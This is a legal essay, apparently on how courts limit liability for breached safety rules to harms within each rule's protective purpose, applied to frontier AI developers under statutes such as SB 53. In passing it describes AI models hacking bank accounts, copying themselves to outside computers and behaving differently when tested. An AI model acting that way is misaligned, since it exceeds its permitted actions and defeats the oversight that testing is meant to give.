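# Which harms an AI safety standard is meant to prevent, and why the answer decides liability

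## When breaking a safety rule leads to a duty to pay

The law may require a company that builds advanced AI models to test each one for a particular danger, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose a developer skips the test, and the model later causes a different kind of harm that the test would have revealed. In many legal systems, whether breaking the rule makes the developer liable to the victims depends on the rule's protective purpose, meaning the harms it is meant to prevent and the people it is meant to protect.

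This limit belongs to tort law, which lets an injured person sue for compensation even without a contract with whoever caused the injury. The most common tort claim is negligence, which rests on carelessness and needs no special AI statute. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that an AI company already owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. When they wrote, courts had decided few if any cases about the developers of general-purpose models, so it is still partly uncertain how judges will apply the old principles to them.

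### What a victim has to prove

American lawyers usually divide a negligence claim into four or five elements. *Thompson v. Kaczinski*, an Iowa Supreme Court decision written by Justice Hecht (2009), illustrates them. A couple took a trampoline apart and left the pieces loose in their yard, about thirty-eight feet from a gravel road. A few weeks later, a storm blew the top onto the road. A pastor swerved to avoid it, and his car rolled into the ditch. On those facts, the elements are as follows.

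- Duty: the defendant had an obligation to take care. People who live beside a road must take reasonable care not to let their belongings obstruct it.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than that. Leaving the trampoline untied for weeks may qualify.
- Factual cause: without the breach, the harm would not have happened. If the couple had tied the trampoline down, it would probably have stayed in the yard.
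- Scope of liability: the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. A crash is the obvious danger of letting a large object blow onto a road.
- Damage: the victim suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates. The pastor was hurt; a fright and a near miss would probably not have been enough.

The Iowa court held that the couple owed a duty, overturned a ruling that had ended the case early, and sent the other questions to trial. It did not find that the couple had been careless.

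English judges ask much the same questions in a different order. The lead judgment in the UK Supreme Court's *Khan (Respondent) v Meadows (Appellant)* (2021) sets out six. A judge first asks whether the law compensates this type of harm at all, then which risks the defendant had a duty to guard against, whether the defendant breached that duty, and whether the breach in fact caused the loss. The fifth question is whether the particular loss is connected closely enough to the subject of the duty, and the sixth is whether anything else, such as remoteness, bars recovery. Lord Burrows agreed with the result but found the six steps unhelpful and proposed seven of his own. The disagreement is more about presentation than substance, since every version includes matching the harm to the duty.

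### Why factual cause is not enough

Under the usual "but for" test, a defendant's conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, uses similar wording in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law. It defines conduct as a factual cause when "the harm would not have occurred absent the conduct" (quoted in Reynolds and Scales, *The “New” Duty and Causation Analysis*, 2010). A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it. By 2010, Iowa's highest court had adopted the Third Restatement's approach to both duty and causation, while Delaware's had rejected its account of duty.

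The test is sometimes easy to meet in an AI case. If a fully autonomous car drives into a highway barrier, few people will dispute that the driving system caused the crash. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expects the test to be harder to meet when the developer replies that further precautions would have made no difference. A developer that skipped a safety test can easily give that reply. The victim has to show that the safety test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have repaired the model, restricted it or held it back.

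*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, contains evidence for both sides of that argument. Several companies added safeguards to models before releasing them in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. So developers do sometimes act on test results. But models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could argue that its model would have behaved well in testing and been released unchanged.

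Even when the victim can prove factual cause, the but-for test is too broad to settle liability. The pastor would not have crashed without the storm, or without the second church. Careless conduct can also have consequences unrelated to what made it careless. In the Restatement's example, which Hecht repeats, a hunter comes home and hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. She would not have broken the toe if the hunter had kept the gun, but he is not liable for the injury. Handing her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, and an unloaded gun would have done the same damage to her foot.

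Under the harm-within-the-risk test, a careless person is liable only for harms arising from the risks that made the conduct careless. To apply it, a court identifies the range of harms that the conduct risked and checks whether the victim's harm falls within it. Courts have traditionally called this part of the claim "proximate cause". The Restatement uses "scope of liability" instead, because jurors tended to take "proximate cause" to mean the cause nearest in time or place.

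### The same limit on breached rules

Ordinarily a jury decides what a reasonable person would have done. A safety statute can greatly shorten that step, because the legislature has already decided what people in the defendant's position must do, and the victim can point to the breach. The scope-of-the-rule doctrine limits this shortcut, so that breaking a rule creates liability only for harms within the rule's protective purpose. Courts apply a two-part purpose test, asking whether the harm is the kind the rule was meant to prevent and whether the victim is someone it was meant to protect.

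In the United States the shortcut is called negligence per se. The State of California's *Evidence Code section 669* applies it under four conditions. The defendant must have violated a statute, ordinance or regulation of a public entity, and the violation must have proximately caused death or injury to a person or property. The other two conditions are the purpose test: the injury must have resulted from the kind of occurrence the rule was designed to prevent, and the victim must belong to the class of people it was designed to protect. If all four hold, the court presumes that the defendant was careless. The defendant can rebut this presumption by proving that it did what a person of ordinary prudence who wanted to obey the law might have done. Courts elsewhere may treat the violation as conclusive proof of negligence.

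English law has a separate claim for breach of statutory duty, with the same limit. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), the owner of sheep washed off a ship could not rely on a rule requiring pens, because the rule was meant to prevent disease. German lawyers call the limit *Schutzzweck der Norm*, the protective purpose of the rule. One basis for it is section 823(2) of the civil code, which makes a person liable for breaching a statute "intended to protect another person" (translation from LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*).

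German courts also apply the idea beyond statutes of that sort. In *BGHZ 27, 137* (1958), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, applied it to the code's general protection of body, health and property. A motorcyclist injured in a collision was charged with speeding and acquitted, then claimed the cost of his defence from the other driver's heir. The court accepted that the code's protection covers medical costs, repairs and lost earnings, but held that it does not cover the defence costs, because every citizen runs the risk of prosecution, with or without an accident. The court could leave open whether the other driver's bad driving had caused those costs, because causation and protective purpose are separate requirements and a claim must meet both.

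The Dutch name is *relativiteit*. Under article 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code, as the law firm MAAK paraphrases it, nobody has to pay for damage that the breached norm does not serve to protect against. One Dutch case closely resembles AI testing. Public authorities wrongly certified a ship, which then sank, and the Dutch Supreme Court held that they were not liable because the resulting damage lay outside the purpose of the certification rules. Den Hollander (2016), in *The Relativity of Statutory Provisions*, reports that critics accused the court of quietly making choices that belonged to the legislature. He explains that the court had to choose because legislatures seldom give any indication, in the text or the legislative history, of what a provision protects.

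A plaintiff who loses the argument about a statute may still have a claim for ordinary negligence. The pastor in Iowa also relied on a statute against obstructing highways. That claim failed because the court read the statute as covering only deliberate obstruction, but his negligence claim went ahead. Someone harmed by an AI model could likewise drop the breached rule and argue that the developer was careless by general standards. But without the presumption, they would have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done, and the harm-within-the-risk test would still apply.

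### What AI developers do to test their models

These rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions. Legislatures often define them by the amount of computing used in training, because "most capable" is too imprecise. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), usually known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later modifications. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

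An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, usually aimed at a named danger. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people perform a task with the model's help and without it, for example using only the internet. Red-teaming is more open-ended. A team searches for ways to make the model fail or cause harm, often by trying inputs that might provoke bad behaviour. It is usually easy to say what harm a biological weapons evaluation is meant to prevent. The purpose of a duty to red-team is less obvious, because red-teaming is done partly to find problems that nobody has listed.

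A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. It may set out which test results would lead the company to add safeguards or delay a release. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such documents in 2025.

Misalignment is a model's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. It differs from misuse, where the model does what a malicious person wants. A misalignment harm results when a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a model to make money, and the model does so by hacking into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer predicted this, though the developer arguably could have foreseen something like it. Such harms are difficult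 for the purpose test because a legislature can name a biological attack in advance much more easily than it can list the ways a model might make money.

### Statutes, technical standards and company policies

A developer may be subject to three kinds of standard, and breaking each kind has different consequences in court. Statutes and regulations, issued by a legislature or public agency, bind everyone they cover. They are the usual basis for negligence per se, and California's presumption of negligence applies only to rules of a public entity.

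Voluntary technical standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, come from expert bodies and are not binding by themselves. Courts can still use them as evidence of what reasonable care requires, and generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards as a strong sign of negligence. Following them helps a defendant but does not guarantee success, because a whole industry may be careless. A standard must also be specific enough for a court to tell whether the defendant followed it. Choi doubts that the American framework is specific enough, because it lists broad principles such as safety and fairness, leaves the choice of thresholds to human judgment, and acknowledges that experts do not agree on how to measure those principles.

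Safety frameworks began as policies that developers wrote for themselves. In California, SB 53 now requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so a developer that ignores its own framework also violates the statute. It is unclear whether that violation would trigger the presumption of carelessness. A victim could argue that the duty to comply comes from the legislature. The developer could answer that the particular test it skipped appears only in its own policy, which no public entity wrote. The victim's argument seems stronger, since the legislature made compliance compulsory, but the harm would still have to pass the purpose test.

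### Fines and compensation

A regulator can fine a breach even if it harms no one, but compensation requires a loss. As Choi notes, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but is not liable in negligence. Similarly, under SB 53, a large developer that departs from its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the state does not have to link the violation to any harm.

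Only California's Attorney General can sue for that penalty, but SB 53 preserves existing rights and remedies under other law, so an injured person can still bring a negligence claim and try to rely on the breach. Courts do not appear to have applied the purpose test to a frontier AI statute yet. A good deal of money could depend on how they apply it, because the penalty is capped, while damages rise with the victims' losses, up to whatever the company can pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that possible damages on top of fines give developers an extra reason to obey safety rules, especially rules whose breach a regulator would struggle to detect. That extra reason is much weaker for harms outside a rule's protective purpose.

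## How courts match a breached rule to the harm

A court applying the purpose test must first work out what the breached rule was for, then compare that purpose with what happened to the victim. Courts usually proceed in the following order.

1. The court identifies the provision that the defendant broke and checks that it applied to the defendant's conduct.
2. It decides which hazards the rule's makers wanted to guard against, and whose safety they had in mind.
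3. It compares the injury and the victim with its answers. Both must match.
4. It asks whether the breach caused the injury.
5. It decides how much the breach proves. Depending on the country or state, a breach may settle that the defendant was careless, create a presumption, or count as one piece of evidence.

Forell (1990), in *The Statutory Duty Action in Tort*, calls the comparison of hazard and victim a "focus test". A statute is focused if lawmakers intended it to impose a duty on this defendant toward this plaintiff in this situation.

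### Gorris v. Scott

The standard example is *Gorris v. Scott*, an English Court of Exchequer case about sheep washed off a ship. Under the Contagious Diseases (Animals) Act 1869, the Privy Council had ordered ships bringing animals to British ports to carry them in pens. According to LawTeacher's *Gorris v Scott* (2019), the order specified the size of the pens and their flooring. This ship had no pens, which would have kept the sheep on board, so the breach was a factual cause of the loss.

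In *Shelden v. Wichita Railroad & Light Co*, a Kansas decision that relied on the case, Burch (1928) quotes all three judges. Chief Baron Kelly would have allowed the claim if protecting animals from the sea had been "the object, or among the objects" of the Act, but he found no sign that it was. The preamble described the danger that sheep and cattle would catch diseases on their way to the country, and he concluded that all the Act's provisions were meant to prevent this. Baron Pigott accepted that the shipowner's breach of the rule had caused the loss, but he did not think Parliament had tried to regulate a carrier's duties "for all purposes". Baron Pollock was prepared to suppose that pens were a good way of keeping animals on board, but this made no difference because nobody had required them for that reason.

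Under Kelly's wording, a rule can have several purposes, and a claimant needs only one that fits the harm. Pollock's point makes claims harder to win, because it means a precaution can help against a danger that was not one of the reasons for requiring it.

An AI counterpart might be a rule requiring developers to filter dangerous biology papers out of their training data. Suppose a developer ignores the rule, and its model later discloses a patient's medical details from one of those papers. Filtering would have prevented the disclosure. But if the rule was meant to keep models from helping to make weapons, that benefit would have been accidental, and the patient is in much the same position as the owner of the sheep.

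### A fence that also stops falling objects

In *DeHaen v. Rockwood Sprinkler Co. of Massachusetts* (Chief Judge Cardozo, 1932), the New York Court of Appeals reached the opposite result on a rule whose main purpose was just as obvious. At a building under construction, one defendant's workers left a radiator ten or twelve inches from the edge of an open hoistway, a shaft for lifting materials. Another defendant's workers knocked it, and it fell down the shaft and killed a man below. The court upheld the judgments against both defendants for ordinary carelessness. It found the case against the general contractor harder to decide because it rested on a New York law requiring a fence around the shaft.

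The chief object of the law was to stop workers from falling in, but Cardozo inferred a wider purpose from the kind of fence it required. On the two sides where workers moved materials on and off, the law allowed an adjustable bar three or four feet above the floor and at least two feet from the edge. The other sides needed a solid or nearly solid barrier. The legislature could have required only a bar on every side if it had been concerned only with people falling, so the solid fencing suggested that it also had falling objects in mind. Even the bar gave some protection against falling objects, since it would remind workers not to store things near the edge. Because the law's purpose extended to falling objects, the contractor was liable.

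Cardozo also said that a claimant cannot win just by showing that a required safeguard would incidentally have prevented the accident. The legislature must have had that hazard, or that class of hazards, in mind. But he also used the accident itself as evidence, reasoning that when a legislature has not listed the hazards, experience may reveal them. On its own, this argument would let almost any claimant win, including the owner of the sheep. In *De Haen* it only supports a conclusion that the design of the fence had already made plausible.

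Similar reasoning could matter for AI security rules. Suppose a law requires developers to guard their models against theft, and a poorly guarded model copies itself to an outside computer and does damage there. The developer would argue that the law was meant only to prevent theft. But if the law also required developers to monitor the commands a model issues, which would do little to stop an outside thief, the victim could argue that the legislature must also have meant to prevent harm from the model's own actions.

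Other courts have read safety rules more narrowly. In *Lang v. New York Central*, which Burch summarises, a railway brakeman was riding on a moving car when it hit a standing car that had no coupler. A coupler would have prevented the injury, and the federal safety law protected workers like him. The US Supreme Court still ruled for the railroad in 1921, because the law addressed the risks of coupling cars together and he was hurt in a collision.

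The California Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Nunneley v. Edgar Hotel* (1950), which the California Law Revision Commission's *Recommendation relating to The Evidence Code* (1966) uses as an illustration. A statute set the height of parapets around vent shafts. The court held that its purpose was to stop people from walking into a shaft, so it did not cover a woman who fell in while sitting on the parapet. This is hard to reconcile with *De Haen*, because falling into a shaft from a seat is surely closer to the obvious danger of a shaft than standing underneath one when a radiator falls. The result depends heavily on how specifically a court describes the hazard.

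### Two American versions of the rule

Under section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), a defendant is negligent if they violate a statute without excuse, the statute is "designed to protect against the type of accident the actor's conduct causes", and the victim belongs to the class of people it is designed to protect. Kritchevsky (2018), in *What Does Law Have to Do With It?*, reports that a strong majority of American jurisdictions recognise this doctrine, called negligence per se, and that courts generally apply it to regulations and local ordinances as well as statutes.

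Section 15 lists the excuses:

- the defendant's childhood, physical disability or physical incapacity made the violation reasonable;
- the defendant took reasonable care in trying to comply;
- the defendant neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the statute apply;
- the violation resulted from the confusing way in which the authorities presented the requirements to the public;
- compliance would have involved a greater risk of physical harm than the violation did.

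An AI developer would probably rely most on the excuse for reasonable attempts to comply. If a statute required an "adequate" evaluation and experts disagreed about what that involved, a developer that had made a serious effort would have a good case.

In a jury trial, the judge and jury share the work of deciding whether the four conditions of California's Evidence Code section 669, set out earlier, are met. The California Law Revision Commission, which proposed the section, explained how they share this work.

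- *A violation of a public entity's rule.* The jury normally decides whether the defendant broke the statute, ordinance or regulation, unless nobody disputes it. Some older cases applied the presumption only to rules with a criminal penalty, but others applied it without one.
- *Proximate cause of death or injury to a person or property.* This too is usually for the jury, unless reasonable people could reach only one answer. In *Moon v. Payne* (1950), the defendant had no permit to burn weeds, and a child suffered burns. The court held that the lack of a permit was not the proximate cause.
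- *The two purpose questions.* The judge decides both, as questions of law.

If the claimant relies only on the statute and the judge finds that the statute was not meant to guard against that hazard or protect that kind of victim, the defendant is entitled to win without the jury deciding whether it was careless.

The text California enacted covers only death and injury to people or property. The Restatement's rule is about accidents and appears in a volume on physical harm. But much of the damage an AI model could do is financial. In the earlier example of a model that hacks into bank accounts to make money, the account holders could argue that stolen money is injured property. A shop that lost a week's sales because the bank had to shut down its payment system would find the presumption harder to use.

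### How much a breach proves

Under the Restatement, an unexcused breach conclusively proves carelessness. Kritchevsky gives the example of a child who drowns in a hotel pool that has no fence. If a state or local law required the fence, the judge tells the jury that the law sets the standard of care, and the jurors decide only whether the hotel broke the law and whether the breach caused the death. They do not consider whether a sensible hotel owner might have chosen not to have a fence.

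California is more lenient toward defendants because they can rebut the presumption of negligence. The Commission gave them the burden of proof to advance the statutes' public policies. The presumption covers only simple negligence, not gross negligence, and a defendant can also use it against a claimant who broke a safety rule.

In Canada, a breach is only evidence of negligence. In the leading case, a grain company called the Saskatchewan Wheat Pool breached the Canada Grain Act by loading infested grain onto a ship at Thunder Bay for the Canadian Wheat Board. The trial judgment, *The Queen v. Saskatchewan Wheat Pool* (Collier, 1979), records that the company did not know about the insects. The Board had to pay for fumigation and sued to recover the cost. It won at trial because the judge held that the Act created a duty the Board could enforce in court, but the Federal Court of Appeal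 disagreed.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Saskatchewan Wheat Pool v. Canada* (1983) went further and abolished the separate tort of breaching a statute. In Canadian law, an unexcused breach is not negligence per se. A breach that causes damage may be evidence of negligence, and the statute may supply a useful standard of reasonable conduct. The Board lost because it had neither pleaded nor proved negligence. If the breach had been treated as conclusive, the company might have had to pay even though nobody had shown that it was careless.

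Canadian claimants must still connect the harm to the duty. Justice Dickson, in a passage that the legal research service Alexi reproduces, pointed out that the other elements of a tort claim still apply when a statute is involved. So the court would have to consider the connection as part of ordinary negligence.

Kritchevsky wants American law to move toward the Canadian approach. She argues that a statute, like an industry custom, can be out of date or badly suited to the facts, and that courts should treat a breach as conclusive only if the legislature intended this. Her argument has some force for AI, where a rule could become outdated within a year or two. But a jury that hears the breach only as evidence has to decide how much testing is reasonable for a frontier model, which is hard for people without technical training.

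### Statutes that give victims no right to sue

A private right of action is a right, granted by a statute, to sue for injuries caused by its breach. Many safety statutes grant no such right and provide only for fines. Breaching one can still support a claim of negligence per se, because the victim sues for negligence rather than under the statute. In *Shahtout v. Emco Garbage Co*, an Oregon Supreme Court decision, Linde (1985) distinguishes two kinds of claim. In one, the legislature has expressly or impliedly given victims a right to damages. In the other, the victim brings a negligence claim under judge-made common law and uses the rule to show what due care required. CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a chapter of a torts casebook, describes this use of a statute as borrowing the standard of care from the legislature.

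The borrowing works only if a negligence claim already exists. Forell imagines a tenant who falls down the stairs because her landlord has not repaired the railing, in breach of a statute on the upkeep of rented homes. At common law, tenants could not sue landlords for such injuries. A judge who allows the claim as "negligence per se" is therefore using the wrong name for it, because the judge is creating a new claim rather than using the statute to strengthen an existing one. Forell thinks judges may do this if it serves the statute's purpose, but that they should admit it.

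People physically injured by an AI model should rarely struggle to show that they were owed a duty, because developers already owe a general duty of reasonable care. Financial losses are more difficult because, according to Forell, courts have traditionally recognised no duty for purely economic injury, and a claimant might need a court to create one.

Judges do not always separate the two kinds of claim. In *Shelden*, a streetcar driver left his car standing on the track for five or six minutes while he went to a filling station. A ten-year-old girl ran out from behind it and collided with a passing automobile. A city ordinance prohibited leaving streetcars in the street unless they were waiting for passengers, and employees who broke it faced a fine of $5 to $25. Burch noted that the ordinance gave no private right of action, and concluded that the claimant could recover only if the city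 had meant to protect the girl as an individual. He thought the city had meant to keep traffic moving, and contrasted the ordinance with rules on storing dynamite and on blinding headlights, which concerned personal safety. The lack of a private right of action did not by itself defeat the claim, but it led the court to examine the ordinance's purpose more strictly.

### What a claimant can argue after failing the test

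Like the pastor in Iowa, the woman who fell from the parapet in California could also argue ordinary negligence, which did not depend on the statute, and she recovered damages. In *Shelden*, the jury had blamed the streetcar company only for breaking the ordinance, so the Kansas court would not consider any other carelessness and entered judgment for the company. The Canadian Wheat Board likewise had no separate negligence claim to rely on. Someone suing an AI developer would be wise to argue from the start both that the developer broke a safety rule and that it was careless by general standards.

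Some courts may still consider the breached rule as part of the ordinary negligence claim. In Oregon, a garbage truck reversed into a child, Michelle Shahtout. The truck had no reversing alarm. A regulation required one on vehicles with an obstructed rear view, unless an observer signalled that it was safe to reverse or the driver first checked that nobody was in the way or could get there. The regulation came from the Workers' Compensation Department, which existed to protect employees, and Shahtout was not an employee.

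Linde agreed with the trial judge that the breach did not settle whether the company had been careless. The legislature had not asked the department to set safety standards for the general public, and the department might well demand more for workers than another agency would demand for everyone. But he disagreed that this was a reason to keep the regulation from the jury. A regulation written for workers might still address a danger they share with other people, and a reversing truck is plainly such a danger. If so, the jury could take the regulation into account, and the company could reply that the regulation required more than ordinary care. By contrast, a regulation protecting workers' skin from a chemical would have little to do with a fire in which that chemical injured a passer-by.

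Linde helps victims of AI accidents. A developer might breach a rule written to protect its own staff from a model that misuses their computers. That breach might not decide a stranger's claim, but a court that followed Linde could let the jury consider it if the stranger faced the same danger.

### A company's own rules

Courts have asked about a rule's purpose even when a company wrote it rather than a legislature. In *Topore v. Boston & Maine Railroad* (1918), the Supreme Court of New Hampshire considered the death of a railroad employee. The claimant relied on the company's printed rule about running trains in passenger stations, and argued that employees needed its protection because the yard was congested. The court pointed out that the rule applied only at passenger stations when a passenger train was there. A rule meant to protect employees would have covered the whole yard, or at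 least the congested part. The court concluded that the company had made the rule solely to protect travellers.

The court's reason for the limit was different from the one that applies to statutes. A company that makes a safety rule implicitly admits that the precaution is reasonably necessary. The jury may use this admission against the company, but only for what the company admitted. A company that requires someone to warn inexperienced workers of a danger has not admitted that the people giving the warnings need one themselves. The railroad had also posted a notice limiting all northbound trains to eight miles an hour. That notice was general enough for a jury to decide whether it was meant partly to protect employees. The jury had received the printed rule on the wrong basis, so the court set aside the verdict and the case had to be retried.

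The same reasoning could apply to a developer's safety framework, although it is uncertain whether a modern court would adopt it. A promise to test whether a model helps novices make biological weapons would be an admission about that danger and perhaps no other. A promise to test for any behaviour that could seriously injure people would be more like the speed notice. Unfortunately, a developer can then limit what it admits by describing the aim of each test narrowly.

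Private standards now usually count only as evidence, but they once carried more weight. Kritchevsky notes that in 1841 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied the phrase "negligence per se" to a crew that had anchored at night without the customary lights, which no statute required. She adds that modern courts apply negligence per se to private standards that a legislative body has ratified. This may help a claimant who relies on a developer's breach of its own framework under SB 53, although a court might have to consider the purposes of both the statute and the particular commitment.

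### Where courts look for a purpose

Forell observes that legislatures passing criminal or regulatory statutes usually do not address civil liability in any way a court can determine. Judges therefore have to infer the statute's purpose from several kinds of evidence.

- *The text of the rule.* The places, times and people it covers may reveal its aim, as with the railroad's rule about passenger stations.
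- *Preambles, findings and purpose sections.* The preamble was Kelly's main evidence in *Gorris*. Linde used an Oregon statute that listed the aims of worker safety standards, including fewer lost wages and medical expenses.
- *Definitions.* If a duty concerns a defined risk, a defendant can argue that harms outside the definition are outside the purpose. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk", so this argument is likely to arise.
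- *History.* Linde allowed a court to examine the background to an agency's adoption of a rule, if the parties dispute which risk the agency had in mind.
- *The rule-maker's job.* An agency responsible only for workers probably did not set its standards with the public in mind.
- *The design of the precaution.* A feature that would be pointless against the obvious hazard suggests that there was another.

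These can point in different directions, and the cases don't establish a fixed ranking. Forell accepts that the judge's decision is often somewhat subjective, and quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's remark that describing a legislature's purpose is "an act of creation rather than discovery". That may go too far for cases like *Gorris*, where the Act's title, its preamble and the order itself all concerned disease. It fits *De Haen* better, because the statute named no hazards and Cardozo had to infer the legislature's purpose from the design of the fence it required.

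## Whether the limit is justified

Judges often have to infer a rule's purpose from thin evidence, so a victim can lose because of a limit that no legislature wrote down. The case for accepting this has four premises:

1. A court that uses a safety statute to decide who was careless is borrowing the legislature's judgment, and should borrow its limits too.
2. A defendant should pay only for harms connected with what made its conduct wrong.
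3. People need to know in advance what they may owe for breaking a rule.
4. A breach can lead to harm by coincidence, and nobody should be liable for a coincidence.

### How strong the premises are

*Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld 2014) reviews the Restatement's reasons for deferring to legislatures. A court would be in an awkward position if it called conduct reasonable when the legislature had already made it unlawful. An elected legislature also represents the community with more authority than a single jury, and leaving the same question to successive juries produces unequal results and expensive trials. These are good reasons to use the statute, but weaker reasons for the limit. A legislature that requires pens to prevent disease has probably not decided who should bear the loss of drowned sheep. The torts scholar Clarence Morris, whom Geistfeld quotes, complained that the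 rule in *Gorris v. Scott* lets a legislature limit liability "without ever realizing that it is doing so".

The argument about wrongs doesn't depend on what the legislature decided. Fennell (2022), in *The Gun and the Paperweight*, quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1932 that "it can only be an anomaly, and indeed vindictive" to make a wrongdoer liable to people whose interests he has not disregarded. Zipursky (2009) offers a rationale for the harm-within-the-risk test based on a similar idea, that negligence is a wrong to a particular person. On this view, a developer that skips a weapons test has wronged the people a weapon might kill, but not a bank customer whose money the model steals. This is persuasive if the test had nothing to do with bank customers. It is much less clear that the developer respected their interests if it knew the test would also have protected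 them.

Texas courts consider notice separately from the purpose test. In the Supreme Court of Texas case *Perry v. S.N. and S.N.* (1998), parents sued people who had allegedly witnessed the abuse of children at a day care centre and failed to report it. *Reeder v. Daniel*, a 2001 Texas decision, lists the factors courts must weigh under *Perry*, including whether the statute clearly defines the required conduct, whether it would impose liability without fault, and whether the damages would be ruinous and out of proportion to the violation. The claimant in *Reeder* had already passed the purpose test, and the court still had to consider these factors. A court can therefore address concerns about notice or crushing damages directly. The purpose test is a poor substitute, because a developer can have clear notice that it must run a test even if nobody has listed every harm the test might prevent.

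Almost everyone accepts the premise about coincidence. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough*, a Pennsylvania case from 1899, a tree blew down onto a speeding trolley car. At a lawful speed the car would have been somewhere else, so the speeding was a factual cause of the accident. But speeding could just as easily have carried the car past the tree before it fell. Similarly, suppose an AI developer skips a three-month biology test and releases its model early, and during those three months the model damages a customer's files. The test would have prevented this accident by delaying the release, but it would not have made the model less likely to damage files after release. Skipping the test should not make the developer liable for the damage. Courts can reach that result without asking what the rule was for.

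### Negligence per se as deference

Geistfeld thinks courts have misunderstood how they use statutes. In his view, most safety statutes do not oblige courts to change tort law, but courts choose to defer to a statute when it reflects a policy decision that helps to resolve a tort claim. His example is *Tarasoff*, in which the California Supreme Court had to decide whether a psychotherapist must protect someone whom a patient threatens. The legislature had already decided, in its rules of evidence, that confidentiality gives way when disclosure is necessary to prevent danger. The court relied on this decision to recognise a new duty, although the legislature had been writing about evidence, not compensation.

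He supports the theory with two groups of cases that the ordinary purpose test cannot explain. In one group, the claimant seems to pass the test but still loses. For example, many towns require owners to clear snow from the public pavement beside their land. A pedestrian who slips on uncleared snow seems to be the kind of person the rule protects, but courts often reject the claim.

In the other group of cases, the claimant wins despite failing the test. In *Harned v. Dura Corp.* (Alaska, 1983), a portable tank exploded while a man was filling it with air. The tank did not meet a safety code that state law had adopted for places of public assembly. The man was at a private workplace, but the court let him use the breach to prove that the tank was defective.

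Geistfeld explains both results by asking whether the defendant already owed the claimant a duty of care. In the snow cases, the property owners did not. The Ohio Supreme Court had refused to create a duty to clear public pavements because sudden storms would often make it impossible to perform. An ordinance that enlisted owners to help the city did not remove that problem, so the owners still owed no duty. When a court does recognise a new duty because of a statute, the statute also sets the duty's extent, and the purpose test applies in full. But the manufacturer in *Harned* already owed a duty to everyone its design foreseeably endangered, and the court used the statute only to help decide how much care that duty required.

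A legislature that requires a precaution has decided that its burden is reasonable given the expected harm the legislature had in mind, where expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The burden must also be reasonable when the expected harm from other foreseeable risks is added, because extra danger can only strengthen the case for the precaution. For existing duties, Geistfeld therefore concludes that an unexcused breach also proves carelessness toward the victims of those other risks. He makes an exception where the extra liability would frustrate the statute's purpose, in which case the statute would displace the claim altogether.

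This would matter a great deal for AI, because developers already owe a duty of care to people their models might physically injure. If a required test would have prevented such an injury, the victim could rely on the developer's failure to run it, even if the legislature was thinking only of weapons. The purpose test would still apply to purely financial losses if a court had to recognise a new duty to cover them.

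There are two reasons to be cautious. First, Geistfeld accepts that far more cases follow the usual rule than depart from it. Second, his best evidence that deference still explains the doctrine is the list of excuses that courts accept. They excuse a defendant who made a reasonable effort to comply, even when the statute allows no such excuse, which suggests that they use the statute to decide whether someone was careless and not to carry out the legislature's wishes.

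The calculation may also support too much liability. It shows that the precaution was worth taking, but not that the defendant should pay for every harm the precaution would have prevented. If the calculation were enough to establish liability for all of them, the hunter in the Restatement's example would seem to be liable for the child's broken toe, because the chance that the child would drop the gun added to the danger.

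### The railing that nobody builds

Porat (2009) makes the economic objection to the limit in *Expanding Liability for Negligence Per Se*. He imagines a statute that requires railings beside workplace stairs if an employer has at least five disabled employees. An employer ignores the statute, and an employee who is not disabled falls down the stairs, which a railing would have prevented. Courts would probably reject a claim of negligence per se because the statute was meant to protect disabled people.

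In Porat's numerical example, a railing costs 80 and reduces the expected harm to disabled employees by 60 and to everyone else by 30. Neither benefit justifies the cost alone, but together they come to 90, so the railing is worth building. If the employer has to compensate only disabled employees, it can spend 80 on a railing or expect to pay 60 in damages, and a purely self-interested employer will choose the damages.

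The result is bad for the people the statute was meant to protect. Disabled employees keep falling, and although they are compensated, money rarely makes up for a serious injury. Liability to the other employees would raise the expected damages to 90 and make the railing the cheaper option. This would help disabled employees, even though the extra damages would be owed to their coworkers.

A defender of the limit might reply that the duty exists because of the disabled employees, since without them the employer would not need a railing. Porat answers with the example of a law requiring a trained first-aider at any workplace with more than 100 employees. The duty begins when the employer hires the 101st, but all 101 are part of the reason for it, and nobody thinks that only the newest employee can sue if there is no first-aider.

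He thinks courts notice the unusual danger that prompted a rule and overlook the ordinary dangers that helped make it worthwhile, but he does not argue that a statute's purpose is irrelevant. Two decisions of the Georgia Court of Appeals show that whom a rule protects can depend on which dangers a court considers. In 1950 the court held that a special speed limit near a school did not protect a 35-year-old woman with no connection to the school. Three years later it held that such a limit protected everyone using the road, including a passenger on a trolley.

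Geistfeld has a good reply. If we assume that legislatures take account of every foreseeable risk, whether or not they mention it, the purpose test never excludes a foreseeable harm, and courts have been making a basic mistake since *Gorris*.

### Asking whether the breach increased the risk

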